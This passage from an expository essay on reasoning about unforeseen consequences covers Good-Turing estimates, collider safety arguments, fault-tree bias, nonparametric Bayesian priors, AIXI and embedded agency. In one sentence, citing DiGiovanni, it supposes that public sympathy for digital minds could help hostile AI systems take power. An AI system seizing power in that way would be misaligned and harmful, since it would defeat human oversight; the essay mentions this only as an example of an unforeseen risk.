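If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n observations is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. After n observations, the estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n, which is half a percentage point here.

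The formula does not use the total number of mechanisms. This agent has found 19 mechanisms in 200 interventions, an average of 9.5 per cent, but that average includes the early period when even the most common mechanisms were new. The formula instead estimates the current rate of discovery from the mechanisms that have appeared only once. If all 40 side effects had come from ten mechanisms that appeared four times each, the estimate would have been zero.

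Twelve is a small count, so chance could have made it noticeably higher or lower. A rough 95 per cent range for the true rate is 3 to 10 per cent.

The missing mass also differs from the surprise probability ξ(a), because an agent can model a mechanism before seeing it. The Governor might have thought of snake breeding without having come across a case. If the agent's original models contained five of the 12 one-off mechanisms, only seven count as unmodelled, and the estimate falls to 3.5 per cent.

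An unmodelled effect matters to a choice only if inaction would not also have produced it, so the agent also needs a log of comparable periods in which it did nothing. If unmodelled effects turn up in 4 per cent of those periods and 6 per cent of interventions, intervening adds one in about 2 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have had none.

### A record with no surprises

An agent that has recorded no surprises gets a Good-Turing estimate of zero, which is too confident. It can instead find the highest probability of surprise that would not make such a record very unlikely. If each trial has an independent probability p of surprise, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the agent can say, at 95 per cent confidence, that p is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent bound is approximately 3/n.

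Strictly, this means that if the probability of a surprise were above 1 per cent, a record this long would contain no surprises less than 5 per cent of the time. An agent that began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would reach almost the same bound by Bayes' rule. It would put the probability of a surprise on the next trial at 1/302, or about a third of 1 per cent.

If inaction never surprised the Governor and a surprise had a value of −5, the bounty was justified only if its probability of surprise was below 25 per cent. Eleven trials without a surprise would establish that at 95 per cent confidence. If a surprise had a value of −101, the probability had to be below 1 per cent, which would take about 300 such trials to establish. Showing that the probability was below one in a million would take about three million.

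All these calculations assume that the trials are comparable with one another and with the action being considered. Three hundred bounties in the same district might all depend on the same snake breeders, which would make them far fewer than 300 independent tests. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, although engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability. An engineer could use that figure for a dam of the usual kind, but it would be a poor guide to one on an unusual foundation.

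The calculations also assume that the agent notices its surprises. If it detects only half of them, 300 trials with no recorded surprises give a bound of 2 per cent, and if it detects a tenth, the bound is 10 per cent. Slow effects are especially easy to miss. Slovic and colleagues point out that people had long known that coal power led to mining accidents, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. The cobra bounty would also have looked like a success until people had had time to breed snakes.

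### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Some actions have no track record because nobody has done anything like them before. Physicists who wanted to show that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth had to argue from theory and indirect evidence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests asking how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. Even a unique experiment can then have a track record, because there are many earlier scientific arguments to count.

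Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X | A). Suppose its estimate is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening given a flaw, the second term is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported figure is this close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher.

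Ord and colleagues collected some error rates as a guide to P(not A).

| What investigators counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if all journals received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Hospital drug administrations with a dosing error | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |

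These figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and many of the errors were trivial. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that a long argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake.

An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the situation or in the theory behind the model. The model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A better-informed colleague could have caught this unmodelled pathway. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of the theory behind it. He left out heat from radioactive decay, an unmodelled pathway that no colleague could have caught because nobody had yet discovered it.

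Ord and colleagues apply their method to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the planet into a different form of matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

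The safety case was flawed because it relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often others are destroyed. For the same reason, the absence of past disasters gives no reassurance about effects that would leave no survivors. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument did not make its conclusion false.

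Much therefore depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw in the argument. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

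They also admit that we have very little idea what the figure should be. Retraction rates and dosing errors are some evidence of how often arguments fail, but not of how often a failed argument conceals a world-ending disaster. A defender of the collider could reply that finding a flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking the collider safe without supplying a mechanism for disaster. For black holes to cause one, the collider would have to produce them, and they would have to be stable and grow fast enough to matter.

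Adding separate arguments is a better remedy than making one argument more precise. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argues that they would evaporate. It then argues that if they did not evaporate, they could not shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires. Finally, it argues that even if both claims are wrong, the long lives of dense stars show that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

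Scientists can also use disagreement between separate methods to estimate how often a method goes wrong. Suppose one instrument measures a quantity as 1 and another as −1, each with a standard error of 0.5. The usual way of combining them gives 0 with an error of only 0.35, although 0 is two standard errors from both measurements. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods that instead infer the reliability of the measurements from the data. One allows each measurement to be completely wrong, and the other allows all of them to be somewhat biased. In Hatfield's case studies, both methods roughly doubled the ordinary uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. The probabilities they gave for those values usually differed by about a factor of ten. Neither method helps if every instrument has the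 same unknown fault, because the measurements will then agree.

### "You never know"

Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, a column in *Physics World*, responds to a writer who claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world in some way nobody has thought of. Crease objects that the same argument could be made against mobile phones, vaccines and genetically modified crops. He adds that someone could even invent a theory that poetry and painting drive people to mass murder, and demand a ban on poets. He distinguishes "established" probabilities, based on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, based on untested assumptions, and thinks it foolish to act on fictive ones.

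Crease is right about the argument he attacks. "Something unknown might go wrong" applies equally to running any experiment and to cancelling it, so, like any uniform reserve, it doesn't affect the comparison. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

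Crease's distinction is less of a problem for Ord and colleagues' method. The rate at which scientific arguments contain errors is an observed frequency, so by his standard it is at least partly established. The chance of disaster given an error is fictive, but so are the tiny probabilities that some defenders of colliders offer. A physicist who had worked on the black-hole study spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody has observed a frequency that low, so if fictive probabilities are no guide to action, this one cannot show that the collider is safe.

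### Why people guess too low

An agent without a log might judge how complete its model seems and reserve credence accordingly. A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein suggests that the amount reserved will be much too low. They gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a category for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

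Other participants saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. They were told that the categories probably did not cover every possibility. If they had allowed for what was missing, their figure for "all other problems" would have matched the first group's total for the missing branches and "all other problems".

| Participants and missing branches | "All other problems" | Figure needed to match the full tree |
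|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 93 people who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent. Removing starting, ignition and mischief from the tree should have multiplied that figure by six, but it less than doubled. As Slovic and colleagues put it, "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind." The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, reserved about half of what they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

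The right-hand column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from data on actual cars. Seeing six categories may have led those people to spread their estimates too widely. The experiment therefore shows that people's reserve depends far too much on how someone draws the diagram, but not what the correct reserve would have been.

Later research suggests that the problem is largely one of memory and imagination. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations and found that the main problem was biased availability, the tendency to judge causes by how easily they come to mind. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged in also contributed. In the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still allowed too little for missing branches.

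An agent that has to guess might therefore double or triple its first estimate. This correction is crude, since it comes from one experiment about cars, but it is probably better than none.

### When the past rate is the wrong rate

A careful log avoids this bias but can have others. The Good-Turing method treats each logged effect as a random draw from all the effects that occur, but which effects people discover depends on where they look. DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that a bias towards action could make people notice possibilities that favour intervening, while risk aversion could do the opposite. Personal interests and chance conversations also affect which ideas occur to people.

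DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, and then realises that public sympathy might make it easier for hostile AI systems to take power. To use Bayes' rule to work out how much more pessimistic to become about the possibilities still undiscovered, the campaigner would need to know how likely they were to think of this danger under different assumptions about what else is out there. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can estimate this precisely enough to guide a choice.

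His argument is about the total consequences of an action, for everyone and over the whole future, and he accepts that precision is easier for local goals. The Governor's likely bias is easy to identify, because people who sell him farmed cobras have good reason to hide the farming. He could have inspectors search randomly chosen villages, each equally thoroughly.

Even if the log is accurate and an agent's estimates are right on average across all plans, its estimate for the plan it chooses as best will tend to be too high. Suppose the agent compares ten equally good plans, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. It will overestimate the plan that looks best by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is about 3.2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

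Unmodelled harms tend to be more common among the plans an agent would consider choosing than among all its possible plans. When the agent's model includes a harm, the plan that causes it gets a lower score and usually drops out, but a harm that the model omits doesn't lower the score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans have a serious unmodelled harm, and that 30 plans look excellent to the agent, of which 10 are harmless and 20 have no fault except the unmodelled harm. The rate of unmodelled harm is then 5 per cent among all the plans, but 67 per cent among the 30 that the agent would consider choosing. Layzell's evolutionary search similarly kept circuits that scored well by picking up radio signals. An agent should therefore estimate its surprise probability from plans that it chose by an equally intensive search, not from ordinary ones.

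Even a correct rate of surprises doesn't measure how bad they are. Suppose one kind of surprise happens in 5 per cent of trials and causes a loss of 20 units, while another happens once in 1,000 trials and causes a loss of 10,000. The rare kind causes an average loss of 10 units per trial, compared with 1 for the common kind. But about 74 per cent of logs with 300 trials would contain no example of the rare kind, so most agents would base their surprise value on the mild surprises they had seen.

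The frequency of an event can be a misleading guide to the losses it causes. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees made floods rarer but also gave people a false sense of security, so more of them built on the flood plain, and damage per flood rose enough to increase average yearly losses. They also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains tended to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

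### Checking whether the models do as well as they should

An agent can also look for signs that its current models are missing something by checking how well they predict. A model that gives probabilities implies how accurate its predictions should be. If every model the agent considers is clearly less accurate than its probabilities imply, the truth is probably not among them.

A common measure of accuracy is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. If a model gives a reward a probability of 75 per cent, its expected score is

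0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.56.

If the reward in fact comes half the time, the average score will be about −0.84.

This test would help Halpern and colleagues' agent, which switches forever between right and left although each is rewarded only half the time. After 100 choices of right, the model that favours right predicts about 75 rewards, with a standard deviation of 4.3, but the agent will have received about 50, which is nearly six standard deviations too few. The model that favours left is equally inaccurate about left. Each model is accurate about the choice it doesn't favour, so the agent has to check each one against the whole record.

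The agent could then give its catch-all a rough likelihood, such as an even chance of reward on every trial. After 100 typical trials of each choice, the evidence would favour the catch-all over either model by nearly two million to one. A catch-all that started with 1 per cent of the agent's credence would end up with more than 99.99 per cent.

People can run a simpler version by stating ranges for unknown quantities. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value fell outside them 20 to 50 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 2 per cent. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it.

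A bad predictive score doesn't prove that a pathway is missing, because a wrong number in an otherwise complete model can also produce one. A good score can also be misleading. A tribe that believes its ritual makes the sun rise, and performs it before every sunrise, will predict each sunrise correctly until it skips the ritual.

Researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to test an estimate of its probability, so Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. An engineer whose model gives a dam one chance in 10,000 of collapsing could also use it to predict how often such dams leak. If they leak ten times as often as the model predicts, the engineer has reason to distrust the figure for collapse before any dam has failed.

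## Prior distributions with no fixed number of causes

The hypothesis "none of my models is right" makes no specific predictions, so an agent that uses it as a catch-all has to guess how well it fits the evidence. Bayesian statisticians can avoid this guess by starting with a class of models so large that it already includes the missing pathway, at some small prior probability. Every model in the class makes predictions, so updating by Bayes' rule can raise the probability of the right one as evidence arrives. The class can range from a modest rule for counting new kinds of event to the set of all worlds a computer could simulate.

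### The chance of a new kind

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, discusses a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 for the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. Imagine an urn with one coloured ball for each of t known species and one black ball, which stands for a new species. After drawing a coloured ball, we return it with another of the same colour, and after drawing the black ball, we return it with a ball of an entirely new colour. After N draws, the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, only one of which is black, so the chance that the next draw is a new species is 1/(N + t + 1).

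The *Dirichlet process* is the same urn with no known species at the start and a black ball that counts as α balls. After n observations, of which nₖ were of kind k,

P(new kind) = α / (α + n)

P(kind k again) = nₖ / (α + n).

With α = 2, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is 17 per cent after 10 observations, 2 per cent after 100 and 0.2 per cent after 1,000. New kinds never stop appearing, but the agent should expect about 8 in its first 100 observations and only about 18 in its first 10,000.

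According to Teh's *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2012), Ferguson formally defined the process in 1973, and statisticians have rediscovered it many times as the limit of models with a finite number of kinds. Teh's slides *DP and HDP Tutorial* (2007) show how infinitely many kinds can have probabilities that add up to 1. The method is like breaking a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off what remains, and so on, where the length of each piece is the probability of one kind. With α = 2, on average each break removes a third of the remaining stick, and about 1.7 per cent is left for all the other kinds after ten breaks.

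An agent can apply this to its own actions by keeping a separate count for each class of action. An official with records of 100 bounties and four releases of a new predator would put the chance of a new kind of result at 2 per cent for the next bounty and 33 per cent for the next release. The process also provides a surprise value, v*. The agent chooses a *base distribution* at the start, and the properties of each new kind are drawn from it, so v* is the average utility of a random draw.

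In return, the agent has to accept a strong assumption about how common different kinds are. The log of 200 interventions with 12 one-off mechanisms, for which the Good-Turing estimate was 6 per cent, contains 20 kinds of result, counting "no side effect" as one. The best-fitting α is about 5.3, which gives a new kind a probability of 2.6 per cent under the Dirichlet process. But with that α, the expected number of one-offs is about five, and the log has 12. The process fits this log badly, so the agent has reason to prefer the Good-Turing estimate.

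The process also assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which is a poor assumption for an official who has offered 99 small bounties and is now planning an enormous one.

### Several causes at once

The Dirichlet process assigns each observation to exactly one kind. But a single bounty might lead people to breed snakes and also to smuggle them in from the next district. The *Indian buffet process*, which Griffiths and Ghahramani review in *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011), allows any number of causes for each observation. Its name comes from restaurants whose lunchtime buffets seem to have an endless supply of dishes. Applied to interventions and the mechanisms they trigger, it works as follows:

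1. The first intervention triggers a random number of mechanisms, with an average of α.
2. Intervention number i triggers each known mechanism with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier interventions that triggered it.
3. It also triggers a random number of new mechanisms, with an average of α/i.

The random numbers in steps 1 and 3 follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events. With α = 2, each intervention triggers two mechanisms on average. The first 100 interventions reveal about ten mechanisms in total, and the 101st has a 2 per cent chance of revealing at least one more.

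Griffiths and Ghahramani derive these rules from a finite list. Suppose there are K possible mechanisms, each with its own unknown probability of operating, and these probabilities average α/(α + K). An intervention then triggers Kα/(α + K) mechanisms on average. With α = 2, this is 1.67 for a list of 10 and 1.996 for a list of 1,000, and it approaches 2 as the list grows. The derivation still works for an infinite list because almost none of its mechanisms operate in any finite record.

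### Finding hidden causes in data

*A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes* (Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2012, dating from 2006) uses the buffet process to infer diseases from symptoms. The process provides a prior over tables with a row for each symptom and a column for each possible disease, with a 1 wherever the disease can cause the symptom. Here the rows are symptoms instead of interventions, and the columns are diseases instead of mechanisms.

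Each disease that a patient has produces each of its symptoms with probability λ, and any symptom can also appear by itself with probability ε. A patient with k diseases that cause a symptom therefore shows it with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ × (1 − ε).

In the simulations, λ was 0.9 and ε was 0.01, so the symptom appeared in 1 per cent of patients with no relevant disease, 90 per cent of those with one and 99 per cent of those with two.

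The program starts with a guess at the table, which can be empty. It redraws each entry in turn at random, favouring values that fit both the prior and the patients' symptoms. It can also add new diseases, and it deletes any disease that has lost all its links. After enough rounds, it visits each table roughly in proportion to that table's posterior probability.

On simulated data, this method slightly overestimated the number of hidden causes but came close to the true number from different starting points. A rival method, which assumed a finite but unknown number of causes, found too few when it started with one hidden cause.

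Wood and colleagues also tried the method on the records of 50 stroke patients. The hidden causes were 14 damaged regions of the brain, which neurologists had identified but which were not included in the program's input. The program tended to find fewer than 14 causes, which is understandable because five of the regions appeared in only one patient each. A neurologist who looked at its groups of symptoms judged them rather general but not inappropriately mixed. The program also correctly separated the effects of strokes in the left and right halves of the brain, although it had no built-in information about this division.

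Leaving hidden causes out of the class can be worse than having to search for them. In *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026) tested a Bayesian method that considered only graphs without hidden causes. The data came from five-variable networks in which a hidden cause affected two variables that had no arrow between them. In one type of network, the hidden cause raised the average probability of a false arrow between the two variables from 2 to 83 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues call this a "silent failure": the true arrows had an average probability of 87 per cent, about the same as without the hidden cause, so a user would have seen no sign of trouble. In another type of network, confidence in the true arrows fell from 85 to 62 per cent, which would have given a user some warning.

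With more data, a weaker correlation is enough to produce the false arrow. The method starts to favour the arrow once the hidden cause creates a correlation of about √(ln N / N) between the two variables, after allowing for their known causes, where N is the number of observations. This threshold is about 0.21 for 100 observations and 0.04 for 5,000. An agent that trusted the false arrow might try to influence one variable by changing the other, which would have no effect.

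*Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that infers the number of hidden causes from the data, along with the arrows between observed variables, including feedback loops. There must be fewer hidden causes than observed variables, and each hidden cause must affect at least two observed variables. These restrictions help make the answer unique, since a larger class of models would contain more explanations that fit the same data equally well.

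In both methods, hidden causes have no causes of their own. This is reasonable for a damaged brain region in a model of symptoms, but it excludes the variable the Governor is missing, snake breeding, because his own bounty causes it. Even with unlimited hidden causes, a model could not represent the path from bounty to breeding to snakes, although it could represent the overall effect with a direct arrow from bounty to snakes.

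### Every world that a computer could simulate

The largest class in use avoids this restriction by containing every environment that a program could simulate. It belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. An environment here is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and gives probabilities for its next observation and reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the agent's prediction as a weighted sum over a numbered list of all such rules:

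M = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Here νᵢ is the probability that environment i gives to the observations, given the agent's actions, and wᵢ is that environment's prior weight. The weights are all positive and sum to at most 1. One suitable choice is wᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Another gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The list includes a district where people breed snakes for a bounty and a laboratory where the tracks of a circuit board pick up radio signals.

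*Realisability* here means that the true environment is on the list, and so has positive prior weight. Its main benefit is that it limits how far the agent's total log score can fall below the score of someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. If the true environment μ has weight w, the sum M includes the term wμ, so M is at least wμ for any sequence of observations. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the shortfall is at most ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, the shortfall is at most about 13.8, however many observations the agent makes.

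This would stop the agent from switching forever between right and left, which it does because both of its models are wrong. Suppose it gave one-in-a-million weight to the true model, in which each choice pays half the time. Whenever it predicts a reward with 75 per cent probability, its log score is on average 0.14 nats worse than the true model's. Its total expected loss can't exceed 13.8 nats, the natural log of a million, so it can make that mistake on only about 96 trials. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the predictions of such agents converge to the true probabilities even when the future does not resemble the past.

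The guarantee applies only to the actions the agent takes, so the tribe that never skips its sunrise ritual would still learn nothing about mornings without it. Stronger results, about choosing well rather than predicting well, need more than a large class of hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) mentions one for a version of AIXI that somewhat randomises its actions, but that result also assumes realisability.

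The Governor also can't decide what to do before he has any evidence just by knowing that a weight is positive. Given the utilities in the original example, he should reject the bounty if environments in which people breed snakes have a combined weight above one quarter. But realisability requires only that the weight be above zero. With the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), the first environment on the list has a weight of one half and the thousandth has about one in a million. Either could be the one with the snake breeders, depending on how someone numbered the list.

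### New causes in an old vocabulary

A model class can allow unlimited new causes and still restrict what they can be. In the stroke model, each new cause is another column of ones and zeros marking which symptoms on a fixed list it can produce. All causes are equally common and equally reliable, and none can produce a symptom that nobody recorded. Jin and colleagues require hidden causes to follow a bell curve. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) lets hidden variables influence one another in complex ways but requires each to take discrete values, such as on or off. These last two classes therefore have no hidden causes in common.

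The choice of base distribution matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an agent has found ten kinds of side effect, all with utilities between −3 and 3. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 would put all ten in that range 97 per cent of the time. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, would do so 55 per cent of the time, so this result favours the bell curve by less than two to one. But the chance that the next new kind has a utility below −10 is less than one in 10²² under the bell curve and about one in 940 under Student's t. The agent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic surprise therefore comes almost entirely from the distribution it chose before seeing any data.

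An agent can reduce this problem by learning some of its assumptions from data. Wood and colleagues inferred λ, ε, α and the frequency of the hidden causes from the stroke records instead of fixing them. The agent could also divide its credence among several base distributions. It would still have to choose the distributions and their initial credences, and with only ten kinds of side effect to learn from, those credences would change little.

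The class of computable environments is much less restrictive, though it too has a fixed set of possible observations. A new outcome can appear to AIXI as a new pattern of old symbols, just as a camera with a fixed number of pixels can photograph an animal that nobody has seen before. Valuing the new outcome is harder. AIXI receives a reward with each observation, so every outcome already has a value. The Governor cares about snakes and money, and he would have to work out for himself what some third thing was worth. Demski and Garrabrant describe an even more awkward possibility, an "ontological crisis", in which the objects an agent values turn out not to exist in its better models.

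### Pathways that the agent cannot observe

Some effects leave no trace in anything the agent observes. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that such a pathway exists, H₀ the hypothesis that it doesn't, and E any evidence the agent could collect. Bayes' rule for comparing them is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₀ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)].

The two hypotheses make identical predictions about E, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds never change.

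Suppose an agent gives 5 per cent probability to a harm that would be visible in one trial out of ten. After 50 trials without it, the probability falls to about 0.03 per cent. If the harm would never be visible, its probability stays at 5 per cent however many trials are run. If the harm begins only after the thousandth trial, its probability stays at 5 per cent for the first thousand. Enlarging the class of hypotheses doesn't help, because it adds no observations.

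The hidden-cause methods leave such causes out. Wood and colleagues' model excludes every hidden cause that has no link to an observed variable. Even causes with links can be hard to tell apart. In one simulated network with more hidden causes than observed variables, two of the causes were indistinguishable from a single combined one given the data. Jin and colleagues show that a hidden cause affecting only one variable can be indistinguishable from random noise in that variable. They can separate the two only by assuming that the hidden causes follow a bell curve and the noise does not.

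AIXI avoids this difficulty only because its rewards are among the things it observes, so a harm it never observes does not lower its reward. This makes AIXI a poor model for someone who cares about the people downstream of a factory whether or not anybody tests the water.

The argument applies only when the two hypotheses predict exactly the same evidence. An agent can sometimes make their predictions differ by collecting more evidence, for example by installing a water gauge or sending inspectors to more villages. It can also use a prior that links the invisible pathway to a visible one. If waste that kills fish upstream would probably kill them downstream too, healthy fish upstream are evidence about the downstream stretch, where nobody looks. The strength of this evidence depends on the strength of the link, which the agent must again judge in advance.

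### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent cannot hold the classes that make realisability plausible. The agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would itself contain the model of the environment. A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. A memory made of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings. If the world contains that memory and one other switch, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states, so the memory can't have a different setting for each state of the world.

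One could reply that a short description can cover a large world. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting conditions. But it could work out their consequences only very roughly. The missing pathway would then be in the agent's class, yet the agent might never discover what it predicts, just as nobody foresaw that Layzell's circuits would pick up radio signals.

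AIXI violates realisability in a different way. It is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so the class contains no world that includes AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter study a version that predicts its own actions and observations together, in a simple environment where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions that no program could generate, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose these actions, but the example shows that including the right environment in the class is not enough if the agent's own behaviour falls outside the class.

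Theorists can restore realisability with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues use it to construct agents that treat themselves as part of the universe. The hypotheses these agents consider include all computable universes and also worlds containing other agents of the same kind. The construction shows that being part of the world does not by itself rule out realisability. But these agents need unlimited computing power, so the construction doesn't help an agent with limited memory and time.

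Without realisability, an agent is still guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best model in its class. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and that its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be badly wrong. The false arrows that Ghosh and colleagues found are a small example of errors in causal structure.

### Which omissions each class covers

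| What the agent left out | Dirichlet process | Buffet process for hidden causes | All computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arrow between known variables | Reserves probability for a new kind of effect, without identifying the variables | Covered if the model also learns arrows between observed variables | Covered if the effect is observable |
| An intermediate variable | Reserves probability, without describing the variable | Covers hidden common causes, but not a variable that the action affects | Covered if its effects are observable |
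| An outcome | Reserves probability and takes the value from the base distribution | Not covered, because the list of observed variables is fixed | Covered as a new pattern of observations, with its value given by the reward |

An agent with limited computing power can use only the first two classes, or a small part of the third. Even a small class would have been enough for the Governor, because he could describe an increase in snakes without knowing its cause. He only had to give that increase enough credence for its expected harm to outweigh the expected gain.

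A doctor prescribing a new drug has a harder problem, because the drug may cause a condition that no variable in the records describes. Adding hidden causes of the recorded symptoms won't account for that condition. The doctor still needs a separate surprise probability for the drug, and a surprise value that doesn't come from the list of symptoms.

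## Agents that add states and variables as they find them

The doctor could also start with an incomplete model and add a variable for the new condition once a patient develops it. Several learning algorithms work this way. Most come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that adds variables this way can leave an effect undescribed until it occurs, but must then notice the effect and still be able to act afterwards.

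### Learning a new variable from a contradiction

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, describe a barley farmer. Each season the farmer chooses a grain and a fertiliser, using a model that links them to soil, rainfall, yield and protein. One year the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer now has to add fungus as a variable and fungicide as an action, and work out where both belong in the causal model.

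Their learning agent detects a missing variable when its evidence seems contradictory. Suppose two harvests have the same yield and protein, the only things the agent thinks it cares about, but one earns a lower reward. In this framework the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on chance, so something else must matter. The agent asks an expert what else it cares about, and the answer might be bad publicity.

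The expert's advice can also seem contradictory, because the expert sometimes tells the agent that another action would have been better in the circumstances without listing them. If the expert recommends pesticide after one harvest and advises against it after another that looks identical to the agent, the agent asks what was different. The answer might be the temperature. Each message contains at most one new term, because the number of possible causal graphs grows very rapidly with the number of variables.

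For every variable, the agent keeps a probability for each possible set of direct causes. When it hears of a new variable, each old set keeps 90 per cent of its probability, and the other 10 per cent goes to the same set with the new variable added. Suppose the agent was 80 per cent confident that grain and fertiliser both affect yield, and 20 per cent confident that only fertiliser does. After it hears of fungus, it gives these two sets 72 and 18 per cent, and gives 8 and 2 per cent to the same sets with fungus added.

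The ratio between the old sets stays at 4 to 1, as reverse Bayesianism requires, so Steele and Stefánsson's objection applies. Hearing of fungus might change what the earlier harvests show about fertiliser. The agent has no record of fungus in those harvests, so it discards its old counts and keeps only the probabilities they supported. This gives it some protection, because new data can soon outweigh those probabilities. In the simulations, it gave them the weight of just 20 trials.

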